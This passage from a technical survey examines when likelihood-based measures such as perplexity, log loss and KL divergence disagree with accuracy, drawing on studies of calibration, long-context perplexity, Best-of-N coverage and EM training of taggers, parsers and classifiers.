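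| Confidence of the new model | Accuracy needed to match a model 50% accurate, 60% confident | To match 80% accurate, 80% confident | To match 90% accurate, 60% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64.6% | 80.0% | 76.3% |
| 90% | 72.3% | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| 99% | 84.7% | 89.3% | 88.2% |
| 99.9% | 89.7% | 92.8% | 92.0% |

The model that starts at chance must gain almost 15 points of accuracy to offset a rise in confidence from 60% to 80%. The last column shows the opposite error, too little confidence. A model that is 90% accurate but only 60% confident has a lower likelihood than one that is 77% accurate and 80% confident. In every column, the required accuracy approaches 100% as confidence does, because the penalty for a single confident mistake has no upper limit.

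Real models are usually more confident about some answers than others, so the curves illustrate a mechanism but do not predict how often it matters. The mechanism was already visible in image classifiers, however. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every confidence level, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 are correct, for example. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the confidence of an old 5-layer network roughly matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but substantially overconfident.

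Guo and colleagues also followed a deep network as it trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes. Over one stretch of training, its error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss on the same images rose, which is overfitting as measured by likelihood. Once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident, and this increases the log loss from its remaining mistakes on new images.

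*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) separates the two effects by splitting log loss into calibration error and refinement error. Calibration error is the part of the loss that ideally adjusting the model's probabilities would remove. Refinement error is the rest, and depends on how well the model's output distinguishes the classes. If the 90% accurate model above is equally accurate whichever label it chooses, its loss of 0.69 nats is 0.37 calibration error and 0.33 refinement error, after rounding. The 80% accurate model is calibrated, so its entire loss of 0.50 nats is refinement error.

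Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended, removes much of the calibration error in practice. It multiplies all the log-probabilities by one number, chosen on held-out data, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. In the example, multiplying by about 0.32 turns 99.9% confidence into 90%. The labels keep the same ranking, so accuracy doesn't change, but the log loss falls to 0.33, and the more accurate model now has the lower loss. Berta and colleagues found that calibration and refinement errors reach their minimum at different points in training, so stopping at the lowest validation loss minimises neither.

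Likelihood and accuracy can rank two models differently even when both are perfectly calibrated. Suppose one model is 80% confident about every question and right 80% of the time, for a log loss of 0.50. Another is certain and correct on half the questions, and on the rest it is 55% confident and right 55% of the time. The second model has a lower log loss, 0.34, but also a lower accuracy, 77.5%. Which is better depends on the use. Someone who can look up doubtful answers may well prefer the second, because its confidence shows which half to check.

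### Averaging over long answers

A language model's answer may be hundreds of tokens long, and log-perplexity averages over all of them. Suppose the correctness of a 1,000-token answer depends on a single number, and the model gives the correct number a probability of 0.001. That token adds 6.9 nats to the total negative log-likelihood but only 0.007 to the log-perplexity.

The effect appeared when researchers used perplexity as evidence that their models could handle long documents. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) reports that LLaMA2, a model limited to 4,096 tokens of context, had a perplexity comparable to that of models built for much longer texts. According to the paper, this is because perplexity mainly reflects how well a model uses nearby words.

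*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation on LongEval, a benchmark in which a model must retrieve a number from one line of a long text. Most of the expected reply repeats the question's wording, and only the number requires the long text. As prompt length varied, perplexity on the number tracked accuracy closely, while perplexity on the other tokens hardly tracked it.

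Ordinary text does not come with its important tokens marked, so Fang and colleagues find them by comparison. For each token $x_i$, they compute how much the full preceding text raises its log-probability compared with only the last $K$ tokens:

$$\log p(x_i \mid \text{all earlier tokens}) - \log p(x_i \mid \text{last } K \text{ tokens})$$

They keep a token if this gain is above 2 and its log-probability given the full text is above −2. The long context must therefore make the token at least 7.4 times as probable and raise its probability above about 0.14. The second condition excludes tokens that are hard to predict with any amount of context. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had a gain above 2.

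Their measure, LongPPL, is perplexity computed only on the selected tokens. One strong model selects the tokens for all the models under test, with $K$ set to 4,096. Across these models, LongPPL had correlations of −0.97, −0.85 and −0.83 with scores on three long-context benchmarks, where −1 would be ideal, while ordinary perplexity had correlations of −0.11, 0.31 and 0.33. Fang and colleagues also fine-tuned models with extra weight on tokens that benefit from long context. In one setting, LongEval accuracy reached 46%, compared with 24% with the ordinary loss. This suggests that the selected tokens affect task performance rather than merely correlate with it.

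However, LongPPL depends on a sharp cut-off. When Fang and colleagues gave tokens graded weights instead, the correlations weakened to −0.43, −0.21 and −0.17. LongPPL is also meant for long contexts, not as a general replacement for perplexity. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared ways of writing out a model's reasoning and found rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL, against 0.82 for ordinary token perplexity. The reasoning chains were short, so correcting for long context could do little to help.

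### A wrong copy with a near-perfect score

Veličković and colleagues prove that averaging can hide an outright error. In their copying task, the model receives a string of bits and a stop symbol and must reproduce the string exactly. The proof applies to compact decoder-only Transformers. Decoder-only Transformers, the usual design for language models, process each position using only that position and earlier ones. They are compact if the vectors representing tokens and their positions stay within a fixed, bounded region however long the input is, as they do in most commonly used designs.

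The argument relies mainly on a continuity theorem from *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025). For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, every model the theorem covers has a threshold $\delta$ that does not depend on input length. If two inputs have the same length and the same last token, and differ in at most a share $\delta$ of their positions, then the model's next-token probabilities for them differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Roughly, this is because the model combines tokens by weighted averages, and a few changed tokens in a long input cannot receive much of the weight. When Pasten and colleagues changed one random symbol in a prompt of 190 zeros, the predicted next token stayed the same in all 100 trials for every model they tested.

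The argument then runs as follows.

1. Suppose there is an endless bitstring, such as all zeros, of which the model correctly copies every initial segment. At each step it gives the right bit a probability of at least $1-g$, with $g$ below 1/2.
2. Choose $\varepsilon$ smaller than $\tfrac12 - g$, and let $\delta$ be the matching threshold. Take an initial segment $\alpha$ of length $N > 1/\delta$ and flip one bit to get a new string $\beta$. The two inputs now differ in less than a share $\delta$ of their positions.
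3. When the model copies $\beta$, its probabilities at each step are within $\varepsilon$ of those for $\alpha$, so each bit of $\alpha$ still has a probability above 1/2. Under greedy decoding, where the model always outputs the most probable symbol, it writes $\alpha$. Its copy of $\beta$ is therefore wrong by one bit.
4. In the log-perplexity of $\beta$, each of the other $N-1$ bits costs at most $-\log(1-g-\varepsilon)$. The flipped bit costs more, but the proof assumes that numerical safeguards keep every probability above some fixed floor, which caps the cost. Divided by $N$, it fades away as the string grows.

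For long enough strings, the log-perplexity of the wrongly copied $\beta$ is therefore at most $-\log(1-g)$ plus an arbitrarily small margin. If the model copies $\alpha$ with complete certainty, the log-perplexity of $\beta$ tends to zero.

Suppose a model copying 1,000 bits assigns probability 0.9999 to each correct bit except the last, which gets 0.001 and is therefore flipped. Its log-perplexity is 0.0070. A less confident model that assigns 0.99 to every correct bit copies the string perfectly, yet its log-perplexity is 0.0101. Summing the losses instead of averaging them gives the same ranking, with totals of 7.0 and 10.1 nats. The less confident model has perfect greedy accuracy because each correct bit has a probability above 1/2, but its total loss is higher because it incurs a small loss on all 1,000 bits.

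The averaging also affects training. Veličković and colleagues show that as length grows and the loss on $\alpha$ falls to zero, the gradient from $\beta$, which training uses to correct the model, also vanishes.

They tested the result on a small Transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits and on Gemma 3 4B, Google's general language model. In both cases, $\alpha$ was a row of zeros and $\beta$ was the same row with a final 1. As the strings grew longer, the models' probabilities and log-perplexities for the two inputs converged. The probability of copying $\beta$ correctly fell sharply, while the probability of continuing $\alpha$ mostly stayed high. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of the line or of its turn too early.

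The theorem applies only to strings longer than $1/\delta$, and it gives no value of $\delta$ for any particular model. It also assumes greedy decoding, although most users sample from the model's probabilities. With sampling, the chance of making any error in copying $\alpha$ is at most $Ng$, or 10% for 1,000 bits and $g = 0.0001$. If $N\varepsilon$ is also small, the model will probably still write $\alpha$ when given $\beta$. The theory does not determine what happens when $N\varepsilon$ is not small, and a model with a large $Ng$ cannot reliably copy even $\alpha$. The proof shows that such failures exist, but not that they are common. Flipping one bit yields only $N$ of the $2^N$ possible strings, and the proof does not establish how often a user would enter one.

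### When the test data differ from the training data

Veličković and colleagues measured how often perplexity picks the wrong model in practice, using parity, the task of deciding whether a bitstring contains an odd number of 1s. The rule is simple, but Transformers have trouble extending it to longer strings. The researchers trained a Transformer for 5,000 steps on strings of up to 16 bits, saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, and tested each checkpoint on new strings.

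On strings of the lengths used in training, log-perplexity and accuracy (measured by micro-F1) had a correlation of −0.94 across checkpoints, so choosing the checkpoint with the lowest perplexity would usually have worked. On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst log-perplexities and was among the most confident. More confident checkpoints were also more accurate on the training lengths, but on longer strings greater confidence made each mistake add more to log-perplexity without making mistakes rarer.

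Veličković and colleagues conclude that distribution shift, a difference between training and test data, is a major cause of wrong selections. This is plausible because training gives a model no feedback on how confident it should be about inputs unlike its training data. However, the evidence comes from a single task, and checkpoints from the same run are not independent trials.

### Coverage: whether the right answer is within reach

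So far, accuracy has meant the accuracy of a model's single most probable answer. Less probable answers also matter in Best-of-$N$, where developers sample many responses and keep the one that a test or scoring program rates best. Post-training by reinforcement learning also samples responses and reinforces the good ones. Both methods need the model to give good responses enough probability to appear among the samples.

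Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with the coverage profile. For responses $y$ drawn from the true data distribution $p^*$, it is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr\left[\frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

Coverage, $\mathrm{Cov}_N$, is the share of responses to which the model gives at most $1/N$ of their true probability, so a lower value means better coverage. If each prompt has one correct response, $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the share of prompts for which the model gives that response a probability of $1/N$ or less. A response with a probability of exactly $1/N$ has about a 63% chance of appearing in $N$ samples, and one with a much lower probability probably won't appear. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage of the desired responses is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-$N$ to succeed, up to constant factors. The theory is less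 complete for reinforcement learning, but they cite earlier findings that a model's Best-of-$N$ performance strongly indicates how well it will do after that training.

Average cross-entropy can miss coverage because it is a mean. The KL divergence is the mean of $\log (p^*/p_\theta)$, while coverage is the probability that the same quantity reaches $\log N$. Imagine two models answering prompts that each have one correct response:

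- Model A gives the correct response a probability of 1 on 98% of prompts. On the other 2% it gives $e^{-500}$, which for a 1,000-token response is half a nat per token. Its average loss is 10 nats per response.
- Model B gives the correct response a probability of $e^{-7}$, or about 0.0009, on every prompt. Its average loss is 7 nats.

Model B has the lower cross-entropy, but with 100 samples per prompt it finds the correct response on only about 9% of prompts, while model A finds it on 98%. Most of A's average cross-entropy comes from a few prompts where it gives the correct response almost no probability.

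The general bound $\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \mathrm{KL}/\log(N/e)$ means that a KL divergence near zero ensures good coverage. But the KL divergence of a whole response tends to grow with its length. An error of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over 1,000 tokens, and guaranteeing a failure rate of 10% from the bound would then take about $e^{201}$ samples. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to length while coverage did not. During training, the KL divergence kept improving even when coverage got worse. For large $N$, coverage predicted Best-of-$N$ success better than KL did.

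Maximum likelihood nonetheless tends to produce good coverage. A model that fails to cover a response in the training data loses at least $\log N$ in log-likelihood on it relative to the true distribution, so a model with many such failures is unlikely to have the maximum likelihood. Coverage can be good even when rare events make cross-entropy terrible. Suppose a response has a true probability of 0.001 and a training sample contains 500 responses. The sample has a 61% chance of not including that response, and a model fitted by counting would then give it zero probability. The KL divergence is then infinite, yet the model fails to cover only 0.1% of responses. Chen and colleagues prove that, for maximum likelihood, coverage improves with more data faster than cross-entropy does, without the same dependence on length.

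Their main theorem assumes that the model family contains the true distribution, and its relevance to a task depends on the training data including good responses to that task. Coverage depends on the unknown $p^*$, so evaluators usually cannot compute it. Chen and colleagues therefore propose choosing among checkpoints with a tournament that uses only measurable quantities. In the graph-reasoning task, the tournament picked checkpoints with better Best-of-$N$ performance than the one with the lowest KL divergence.

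## Experiments that start from labelled data and then maximise likelihood

When a model trained on raw text finds the wrong structures, the likelihood may favour those structures, or EM may have stopped at a poor local maximum. To separate these explanations, researchers estimate the initial parameters by counting in labelled text, continue with EM on unlabelled text, and measure accuracy after each pass. EM never lowers the likelihood, so if accuracy falls, training has replaced a more accurate model with a less accurate one of higher likelihood. A bad starting point or weak search can't explain this, because even a perfect search for the maximum would not return the more accurate model, which has a lower likelihood.

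If EM runs on the same sentences that supplied the labels, simple algebra shows what must get worse. Write $y^*$ for the gold structure of a sentence. Over the whole text,

$$\sum \log p_\theta(x) + \sum \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \sum \log p_\theta(x, y^*)$$

Counting has already made the right-hand side as large as the model family allows. If EM then raises the first sum, the second must fall by at least as much, so the gold structures become less probable given their sentences. Accuracy need not fall, because a gold tag or tree can lose probability and still rank first. If the model family contained the true distribution and there were enough text, counting would already have come close to the maximum likelihood, so EM could raise it only slightly. A large fall in accuracy on plenty of real text therefore points to a mismatch between the model and the language.

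### Merialdo's tagger with more and fewer labels

The fall from 97.0% to 95.2% occurred in the last of a series of runs. Merialdo had 42,186 hand-tagged sentences from the Associated Press, about a million words, and set aside 2,000 of them for testing. Each run started with a model built from none to all of the remaining 40,186 labelled sentences, then applied ten passes of EM to the words of all 40,186.

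| Labelled sentences behind the starting model | Accuracy before EM | Highest accuracy | Accuracy after ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 86.6% (pass 10) | 86.6% |
| 100 | 90.0% | 93.1% (pass 3) | 92.6% |
| 2,000 | 95.4% | 95.8% (pass 1) | 94.4% |
| 5,000 | 96.2% | 96.3% (pass 1) | 94.8% |
| 10,000 | 96.6% | 96.6% (no gain) | 95.0% |
| 20,000 | 96.9% | 96.9% (before EM) | 95.2% |
| 40,186 | 97.0% | 97.0% (before EM) | 95.2% |

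Raw text was valuable when labels were scarce. With 100 labelled sentences, three passes of EM removed almost a third of the errors. With 2,000, the first pass still helped, but after ten passes the model was less accurate than before EM began. Labels helped far more than raw text throughout. A model estimated from counts in 2,000 labelled sentences was more accurate than any that EM produced from 100. The run with no labels never matched a model estimated from counts in 100 labelled sentences, even when Merialdo continued it well beyond ten passes.

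Merialdo also tested whether the method of choosing tags was the cause. The tagger normally outputs the most probable sequence of tags for the whole sentence, but choosing the most probable tag for each word separately is the better rule when accuracy is measured per word. The choice made little difference, with the two rules producing 2,183 and 2,177 errors after ten passes from the full labelled start.

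Restricting what EM could change made more difference. For the 1,000 most frequent words, a million words of hand-tagged text already give good estimates of how often each word takes each tag. When Merialdo held those probabilities fixed, errors rose from 1,365 to 1,784 instead of 2,183, so changing them had caused about half of the added errors. Another constraint kept the overall frequency of each tag constant. In a simpler tagger, where each tag depends only on the one before it, this reduced the final number of errors only from 2,196 to 2,141. EM therefore did more harm by reassigning common words than by making some tags too frequent overall.

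All these figures depend on a dictionary that Merialdo built from the whole corpus, including the test sentences. It listed for each word only the tags that the word received in the corpus. EM could never give a word a tag outside its list, which probably kept the losses small.

### When accuracy rises, peaks or falls

To predict when EM would help, Elworthy estimated an HMM's transition probabilities and emission probabilities (here called lexical probabilities) from hand-tagged text, replaced one or both sets with cruder values, and then ran EM on untagged text.

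Elworthy ran each combination of conditions twice, for ten passes, on parts of the Penn Treebank (a large hand-annotated collection of American English) containing about 50,000 to 500,000 words. The runs fell into three patterns. In the "classical" pattern, accuracy generally rises from pass to pass. In the "initial maximum" pattern, it is highest on the first pass and then falls. In the "early maximum" pattern, it rises for two to four passes and then falls.

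| Starting model | EM on the labelled text itself | EM on similar text | EM on different text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good lexical and transition probabilities | Initial maximum in both runs | One initial, one early maximum | Early maximum in both |
| Good lexical probabilities, uniform transitions | Early maximum in both | Early maximum in both | Early maximum in both |
| Crude lexical probabilities, with good or uniform transitions | Classical in all four | Classical in all four | Classical in all four |

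The crude lexicon ranked each word's possible tags by how common those tags are in the language generally, without using information about that word from the labelled text. Losing that information was enough to make EM useful on every kind of text. With uniform transitions alone, EM helped for a pass or two and then did harm.

Elworthy suggested that EM moves towards a model of roughly the same quality wherever it starts, worsening good models and improving bad ones. Early gains on new text come from learning about words that were not in the labelled text. Merialdo's results only partly support the idea that models converge in quality. The five starting models with at least 2,000 labelled sentences spanned 1.6 points before EM and 0.8 after ten passes, but the models that began with few or no labels were still clearly behind.

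A separate experiment on the LOB corpus of British English showed that a good starting point requires little labelled information. With lexical and transition probabilities taken from hand-tagged text, the best accuracy over 30 passes was 95.96% on the ambiguous words of one test set. With each word's tags merely in the right order of frequency, as a printed dictionary might list them, the best accuracy was 95.40%. With neither kind of information it was 75.49%, well below the 89.22% Elworthy got by giving every word its most frequent tag and ignoring context.

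Elworthy advised skipping EM if hand-tagged text closely matches the text to be tagged, running a few passes if it doesn't, and running EM to convergence only when there are neither labels nor lexical frequencies. Elworthy also tried to automate this decision by predicting accuracy from the KL divergence between the starting model and the re-estimated one, but this failed, and Elworthy suspected that no prediction was possible without outside information. Accuracy peaked before the tenth and last pass in 18 of the 24 runs in the table: all 12 that began with good lexical probabilities, and six of the 12 classical ones. Because Elworthy chose the mix of starting conditions, these counts don't estimate how often EM does harm in practice.

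### What EM changes

Liang and Klein examined what EM does to the predicted structures, which neither tagging study shows in much detail. They trained three models on *Wall Street Journal* text from the Penn Treebank: a 45-state HMM on all 49,208 sentences, an 11-state PCFG on the 7,424 sentences of up to ten words, and a DMV on the 25,523 sentences of up to 20 words. The HMM generated words, while the PCFG and DMV generated sequences of part-of-speech tags.

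When EM started from the labelled estimates, the PCFG's likelihood rose over 100 passes while its labelled F1 fell. The plotted per-sentence log-likelihoods lie between −18.4 and −16.7, so the gain was at most about 1.7 nats per sentence. The HMM and DMV followed the same trend.

Accuracy starts to fall because the first pass of EM reinforces the systematic mistakes of the model trained on labelled data. If the expected counts from the first E-step match the gold counts, the M-step doesn't change the parameters. But if a text has 100 adjectives and the model's fractional counts add up to 110, the M-step sets the parameters as if there were 110, and the next pass starts from those biased parameters.

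To find out which mistakes grew, Liang and Klein first looked at the parameters that changed most. In the HMM, adjectives had become more probable after a determiner and nouns less probable. They checked examples and found that the model was retagging some nouns as adjectives. This work was slow and subjective, and hundreds of thousands of parameters were changing at once, so they built a second model, which they called a meta-model, to track changes in the predictions instead.

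1. After each pass of EM, list the parts of every predicted structure. In a PCFG, a part is a grammar rule $c$ together with its location $l$, which records where the phrase starts, splits and ends.
2. Compare the lists from two successive passes, $R_t$ and $R_{t+1}$, and delete the parts that appear in both.
3. Explain each new part as a replacement for some old one. Nearby parts are more likely matches, and so are kinds of replacement that recur throughout the corpus:

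$$p(R_{t+1} \mid R_t) = \prod_{(c', l') \in R_{t+1}} \; \sum_{(c, l) \in R_t} \frac{e^{-3\,d(l, l')}}{Z_{l'}}\; p\big(c' \mid c,\, r(l, l')\big)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two locations, $r$ describes how they relate (such as whether the new phrase ends earlier or later), and $Z_{l'}$ is a normalising constant. Liang and Klein learned the last factor, the probability that rule $c'$ replaces rule $c$, with another EM algorithm, whose objective has no inferior local maxima. The algorithm outputs an expected count for each kind of replacement, which they called a migration.

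The most frequent migrations made the hidden structures more regular. The Treebank's annotators had tagged nouns that modify other nouns, such as "stock-index", sometimes as nouns and sometimes as adjectives, and the HMM increasingly tagged them as adjectives. Rare states also took on new uses. One state began with only the symbol "#" but soon included words like "Oct." and "Chapter", which also come before numbers.

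The PCFG moved prepositional phrases from nouns up to verbs. In "approved the plan for Europe", this would make "for Europe" describe the approving instead of the plan. Adverbs that modified whole sentences became part of the verb phrase, and many trees became left-branching. Some changes spread from one pass to the next. For example, once the grammar began to treat infinitives such as "to rise" as prepositional phrases, the next pass analysed more of them that way.

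The DMV made the number of dependents more uniform, because having one dependent lowers the likelihood much less than having two or more, as in the DT JJ NN example. Determiners moved from nouns to the adjectives in between, and the variance in the number of dependents of NN fell from 1.38 to 0.41. Adverbs also moved. In "will probably rise", the gold tree attaches "probably" to "will", but the model attached it to "rise". A verb always follows a modal like "will", but an adverb only sometimes does, so the model gained likelihood by giving "will" exactly one dependent on its right.

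Some of the lost accuracy may not reflect worse analyses. A model that always tags "stock-index" the same way loses accuracy if the annotators tagged it inconsistently, and linguists could defend either choice of head for "probably". Treating infinitives as prepositional phrases or making determiners depend on adjectives is much harder to defend.

### The same models on artificial data

If accuracy falls because the model doesn't match the language, it should not fall when the data come from the model itself. To test this, Liang and Klein trained each model on real labelled sentences, sampled artificial sentences from the trained model, and then tried to recover its parameters from those samples.

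They measured the distance between two parameter settings as the average absolute difference between their probabilities, giving more weight to the parameters that the true model uses more. Because hidden states have no fixed numbering, they had to compute the distance under the best matching of states between the two settings. Finding that matching exactly is intractable for an HMM, so they computed lower and upper bounds on the distance.

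| Artificial sentences | Distance from the truth after counting with labels | Distance after 100 passes of EM from that start |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.003–0.005 | 0.022–0.049 |
| 5,000 | 0.0006–0.001 | 0.018–0.039 |
| 50,000 | 0.0003–0.0005 | 0.008–0.016 |
| 500,000 | 0.0001–0.0002 | 0.002–0.004 |

EM still moved away from the labelled estimates, but this was estimation error, which shrank as the sample grew. At 50,000 sentences, about the size of the real corpus, probabilities were off by less than two percentage points on average. Overfitting this small is unlikely to be the main reason the HMM's accuracy fell on real text.

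To study optimisation error, Liang and Klein also started EM from nearly uniform parameters. With 500 sentences, these runs were far less accurate than runs from the labelled start, but the gap narrowed as the sample grew. Runs from both starts eventually reached around 90% accuracy for the HMM and 85% for the DMV, but for the PCFG, runs from the uniform start still trailed by about 10 points. In one example HMM run on 500,000 artificial sentences, likelihood and accuracy both began low and rose together.

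These results surprised researchers who regarded EM as hopelessly prone to local maxima. The parameters of the uniform-start HMMs also moved closer to the true ones, but they did not catch up with those of the labelled-start HMMs as decisively as accuracy did. On real *Wall Street Journal* text, the accuracy gap between uniform-start and labelled-start HMMs also narrowed with more sentences. More text thus made the starting point matter less, but on real text that does not make likelihood a better guide to the correct tags.

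### Later experiments on parsers

Spitkovsky, Alshawi and colleagues (2010), in *Viterbi Training Improves Unsupervised Dependency Parsing*, repeated the experiment with the DMV and found a much larger loss of accuracy than Merialdo did. They varied the maximum length of the training sentences from 1 to 45 words and tested every model on sentences of up to 40 words. When EM started from parameters estimated on labelled data, it lowered accuracy by up to 19.1 percentage points, and the drop was largest when training included the longest sentences.

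They attribute this to the DMV's independence assumptions, which give too much probability to constructions that should be rare. A long sentence has an enormous number of possible trees, and EM divides its counts among all of them, so the unlikely trees together take counts away from the good ones. Viterbi EM, a variant that counts only the best tree for each sentence, lost at most 3.7 points. It also moved away from the labelled solution, but it maximises the probability of the best trees rather than the marginal likelihood.

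Neural grammars remove many of those independence assumptions. A recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG) builds a sentence and its tree step by step, and each step can depend on everything built so far. *Unsupervised Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (2019) describes training one on gold trees and then continuing on the sentences alone:

| Corpus | Perplexity before and after | F1 before and after |
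|---|---|---|
| English | 88.7 → 85.9 | 68.1 → 67.7 |
| Chinese | 193.1 → 181.1 | 52.3 → 51.9 |

These perplexities come from held-out text, so the improvement is not overfitting, yet it brought no gain in parsing. A loss of 0.4 points is too small to count as real harm without repeated runs. The training method may have helped to prevent a larger one. Summing over all trees is intractable for an RNNG, so the researchers maximised the lower bound $F(q, \theta)$ from the proof about EM, which can also be written as

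$$\log p_\theta(x) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(y \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $q$ is a simpler parser, also trained on the gold trees. The second term penalises the grammar when its posterior differs from that parser's. Training also ended once validation perplexity stopped improving, so we can't tell from this result what a long run of pure likelihood maximisation would have done.

### Classifying documents

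Unlabelled data can also help or hurt when the hidden structure is a single label. In *Semi-Supervised Text Classification Using EM*, Nigam, McCallum and Mitchell studied the naive Bayes classifier, a bag-of-words model that generates a document by drawing a class and then drawing each word independently from that class's word distribution. They estimated the model from a few labelled documents and then ran EM with thousands of unlabelled ones. Their objective was the likelihood multiplied by a mild prior that smooths the word probabilities.

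One test used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 20,000 messages from 20 online discussion groups, where the task is to identify which group a message came from. Adding 10,000 unlabelled messages raised accuracy from 20% to 35% with one labelled message per group, from 52% to 66% with 300 labelled messages in total, and from 76% to 78% with 5,500. Across runs, the correlation between the fitted model's log-probability and its accuracy was 0.98. Much of that correlation could come from the runs starting with different numbers of labelled messages. Even so, better starting points led to models with both higher probability and higher accuracy.

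Nigam and colleagues found that likelihood and accuracy diverged on Reuters newswire articles. For each of the ten largest topics, they trained a classifier to separate that topic from everything else, using 10 labelled articles on the topic, 40 labelled articles on other topics, and 7,000 unlabelled articles. EM increased model probability for all ten topics but reduced accuracy for seven. For corporate acquisitions, accuracy fell from 86.9% to 81.3%, and the correlation between model probability and accuracy was −0.99.

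The cause was the class of "everything else", which covered up to 89 topics but had only one distribution over words. EM could fit the articles better by dividing them differently, and in the most probable models the component meant for acquisitions also included many unrelated articles. Nigam and colleagues therefore gave the negative class several components, each with its own distribution, which lets the model represent words that occur together. In a class of sports articles, for example, one component can give high probability to "ice" and "puck", and another to "bat" and "base".

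With ten negative components, the correlation for acquisitions changed from −0.99 to 0.55. Accuracy with unlabelled articles reached 93.1%, compared with 88.0% for the best multi-component model trained on labelled articles alone. Unlabelled text now helped in eight of the ten topics. The algorithm was the same, but maximising likelihood now improved accuracy because the family of models was better suited to the data.

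Those figures are optimistic because Nigam and colleagues chose the number of components by looking at test accuracy. When they chose it by cross-validation on the labelled articles, the acquisitions classifier still reached 91.1%, but the classifiers for four of the ten topics did worse than plain naive Bayes trained without unlabelled text. Fifty labelled articles were often too few to choose the number of components well. On average, EM with the cross-validated number of components did 0.5 points better than plain naive Bayes, while EM with a single negative component did 1.5 points worse.

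### Good starts without labelled sentences

Many languages have little hand-tagged text, so the practical choice is between EM and no tagger at all. Goldberg, Adler and Elhadad (2008), in *EM Can Find Pretty Good HMM POS-Taggers (When Given a Good Start)*, faced this problem with Hebrew. They had a good dictionary and plenty of raw text but hardly any annotation. Their tagset had about 3,560 tags, and each word had 2.7 possible analyses on average.

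They estimated how often each word takes each tag from two kinds of evidence. One was a word's inflected forms. A Hebrew word that can mean "boy" or "gave birth" is probably more often a noun if forms meaning "boys" and "the boy" are more common in the corpus than forms meaning "she gave birth". The other was context. Starting from rough estimates, they alternated between two averages, where $t$ is a tag, $w$ a word and $c$ a context such as the pair of neighbouring words:

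$$p(t \mid c) \propto \sum_w p(t \mid w)\,p(w \mid c), \qquad p(t \mid w) \propto \sum_c p(t \mid c)\,p(c \mid w)$$

The method estimates a context's likely tags from the words that appear in it, and a word's likely tags from its contexts, allowing only tags that the dictionary permits for that word. Goldberg and colleagues then used these estimates as the starting point for EM. They also tried the method on English, with a dictionary drawn from the *Wall Street Journal* corpus.

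| Task | Starting estimates | Accuracy before EM, ignoring context | Accuracy after EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew, full analysis | Uniform | 63.8% | 85.5% |
| Hebrew, full analysis | Word forms and contexts | 79.0% | 88.0% |
| English, 17 tags | Uniform | 81.7% | 88.7% |
| English, 17 tags | Word forms and contexts | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| English, 46 tags | Uniform | 76.7% | 88.3% |
| English, 46 tags | Word forms and contexts | 85.9% | 91.4% |

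EM improved accuracy in every row, and better starts always led to better results. Part of each gain comes from using context, since the tagger in the "before" column tags each word without it. Simple rules about which Hebrew tags could not follow each other lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 87.1% when added to the best start, and about 5% of the sentences in the corpus broke those rules. Starting the transition probabilities from 10,000 hand-tagged words raised accuracy to 89.4%.

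Goldberg and colleagues concluded that learning a good tagger is mainly a search problem, which is a fair reading for starting models like theirs. Those models were much weaker than a tagger trained on a large labelled corpus, for which they cite an accuracy of 96–97%, and EM raised the English tagger only to 91.4% on the full tagset. EM also improved the weaker starting models in Elworthy's and Merialdo's experiments. The Hebrew and English results therefore show that EM can improve a weak tagger, but not that it would preserve the accuracy of a better one.

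Neural grammars can also improve when training starts without gold trees. *Compound Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars for Grammar Induction* (2019) describes RNNGs that first learned from trees produced by unsupervised parsers, then trained on the sentences alone. Both perplexity and F1 improved. The researchers suggest that combining the original parser with a differently structured one may have effectively averaged their predictions. In *Unsupervised Parsing via Constituency Tests* (2020), the same procedure raised F1 from 65.9 to 71.3, perhaps because the RNNG could drop simplifying assumptions that had helped find the initial trees.

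A labelled start is also an unusual test of likelihood, because on the labelled text EM can raise the likelihood only by making the gold structures less probable. Ordinary unsupervised runs, like Johnson's from random starts, begin far from the gold structures and have much more room to improve in both likelihood and accuracy. *Depth-bounding is effective* (2018) reports a modest positive correlation of 0.39 between final likelihood and parsing accuracy in one set of such runs with a PCFG learner.

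## Comparisons across training runs and training objectives

Most systems that learn hidden structure are trained without gold tags or trees, so they can't start from parameters estimated on labelled data, unlike the runs in the last section. Researchers have studied these systems in two ways. Some train one model many times from different starting points and check whether the runs with higher likelihood are also more accurate. Others keep the model fixed, change the training objective, and compare the resulting likelihood and accuracy.

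### Adding brackets to the training text

Pereira and Schabes (1992), in *Inside-Outside Reestimation from Partially Bracketed Corpora*, trained a PCFG on requests for air-travel information, such as "List the fares for flight number 891". They replaced the words with part-of-speech tags and used 700 sentences for training and 70 for testing. The grammar had 15 categories and 48 tags, and it allowed all 4,095 possible rules that rewrite a category as two categories or as one tag.

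They trained this grammar with two runs of the inside-outside algorithm, starting from random rule probabilities. One run used only the tags. The other also used the unlabeled brackets of the gold trees and excluded any analysis with a phrase that crossed a gold bracket.

| Training text | Cross-entropy on the unbracketed training text | Bracketing accuracy on test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Tags only | 2.95 | 37.35% |
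| Tags and brackets | 2.97 | 90.36% |

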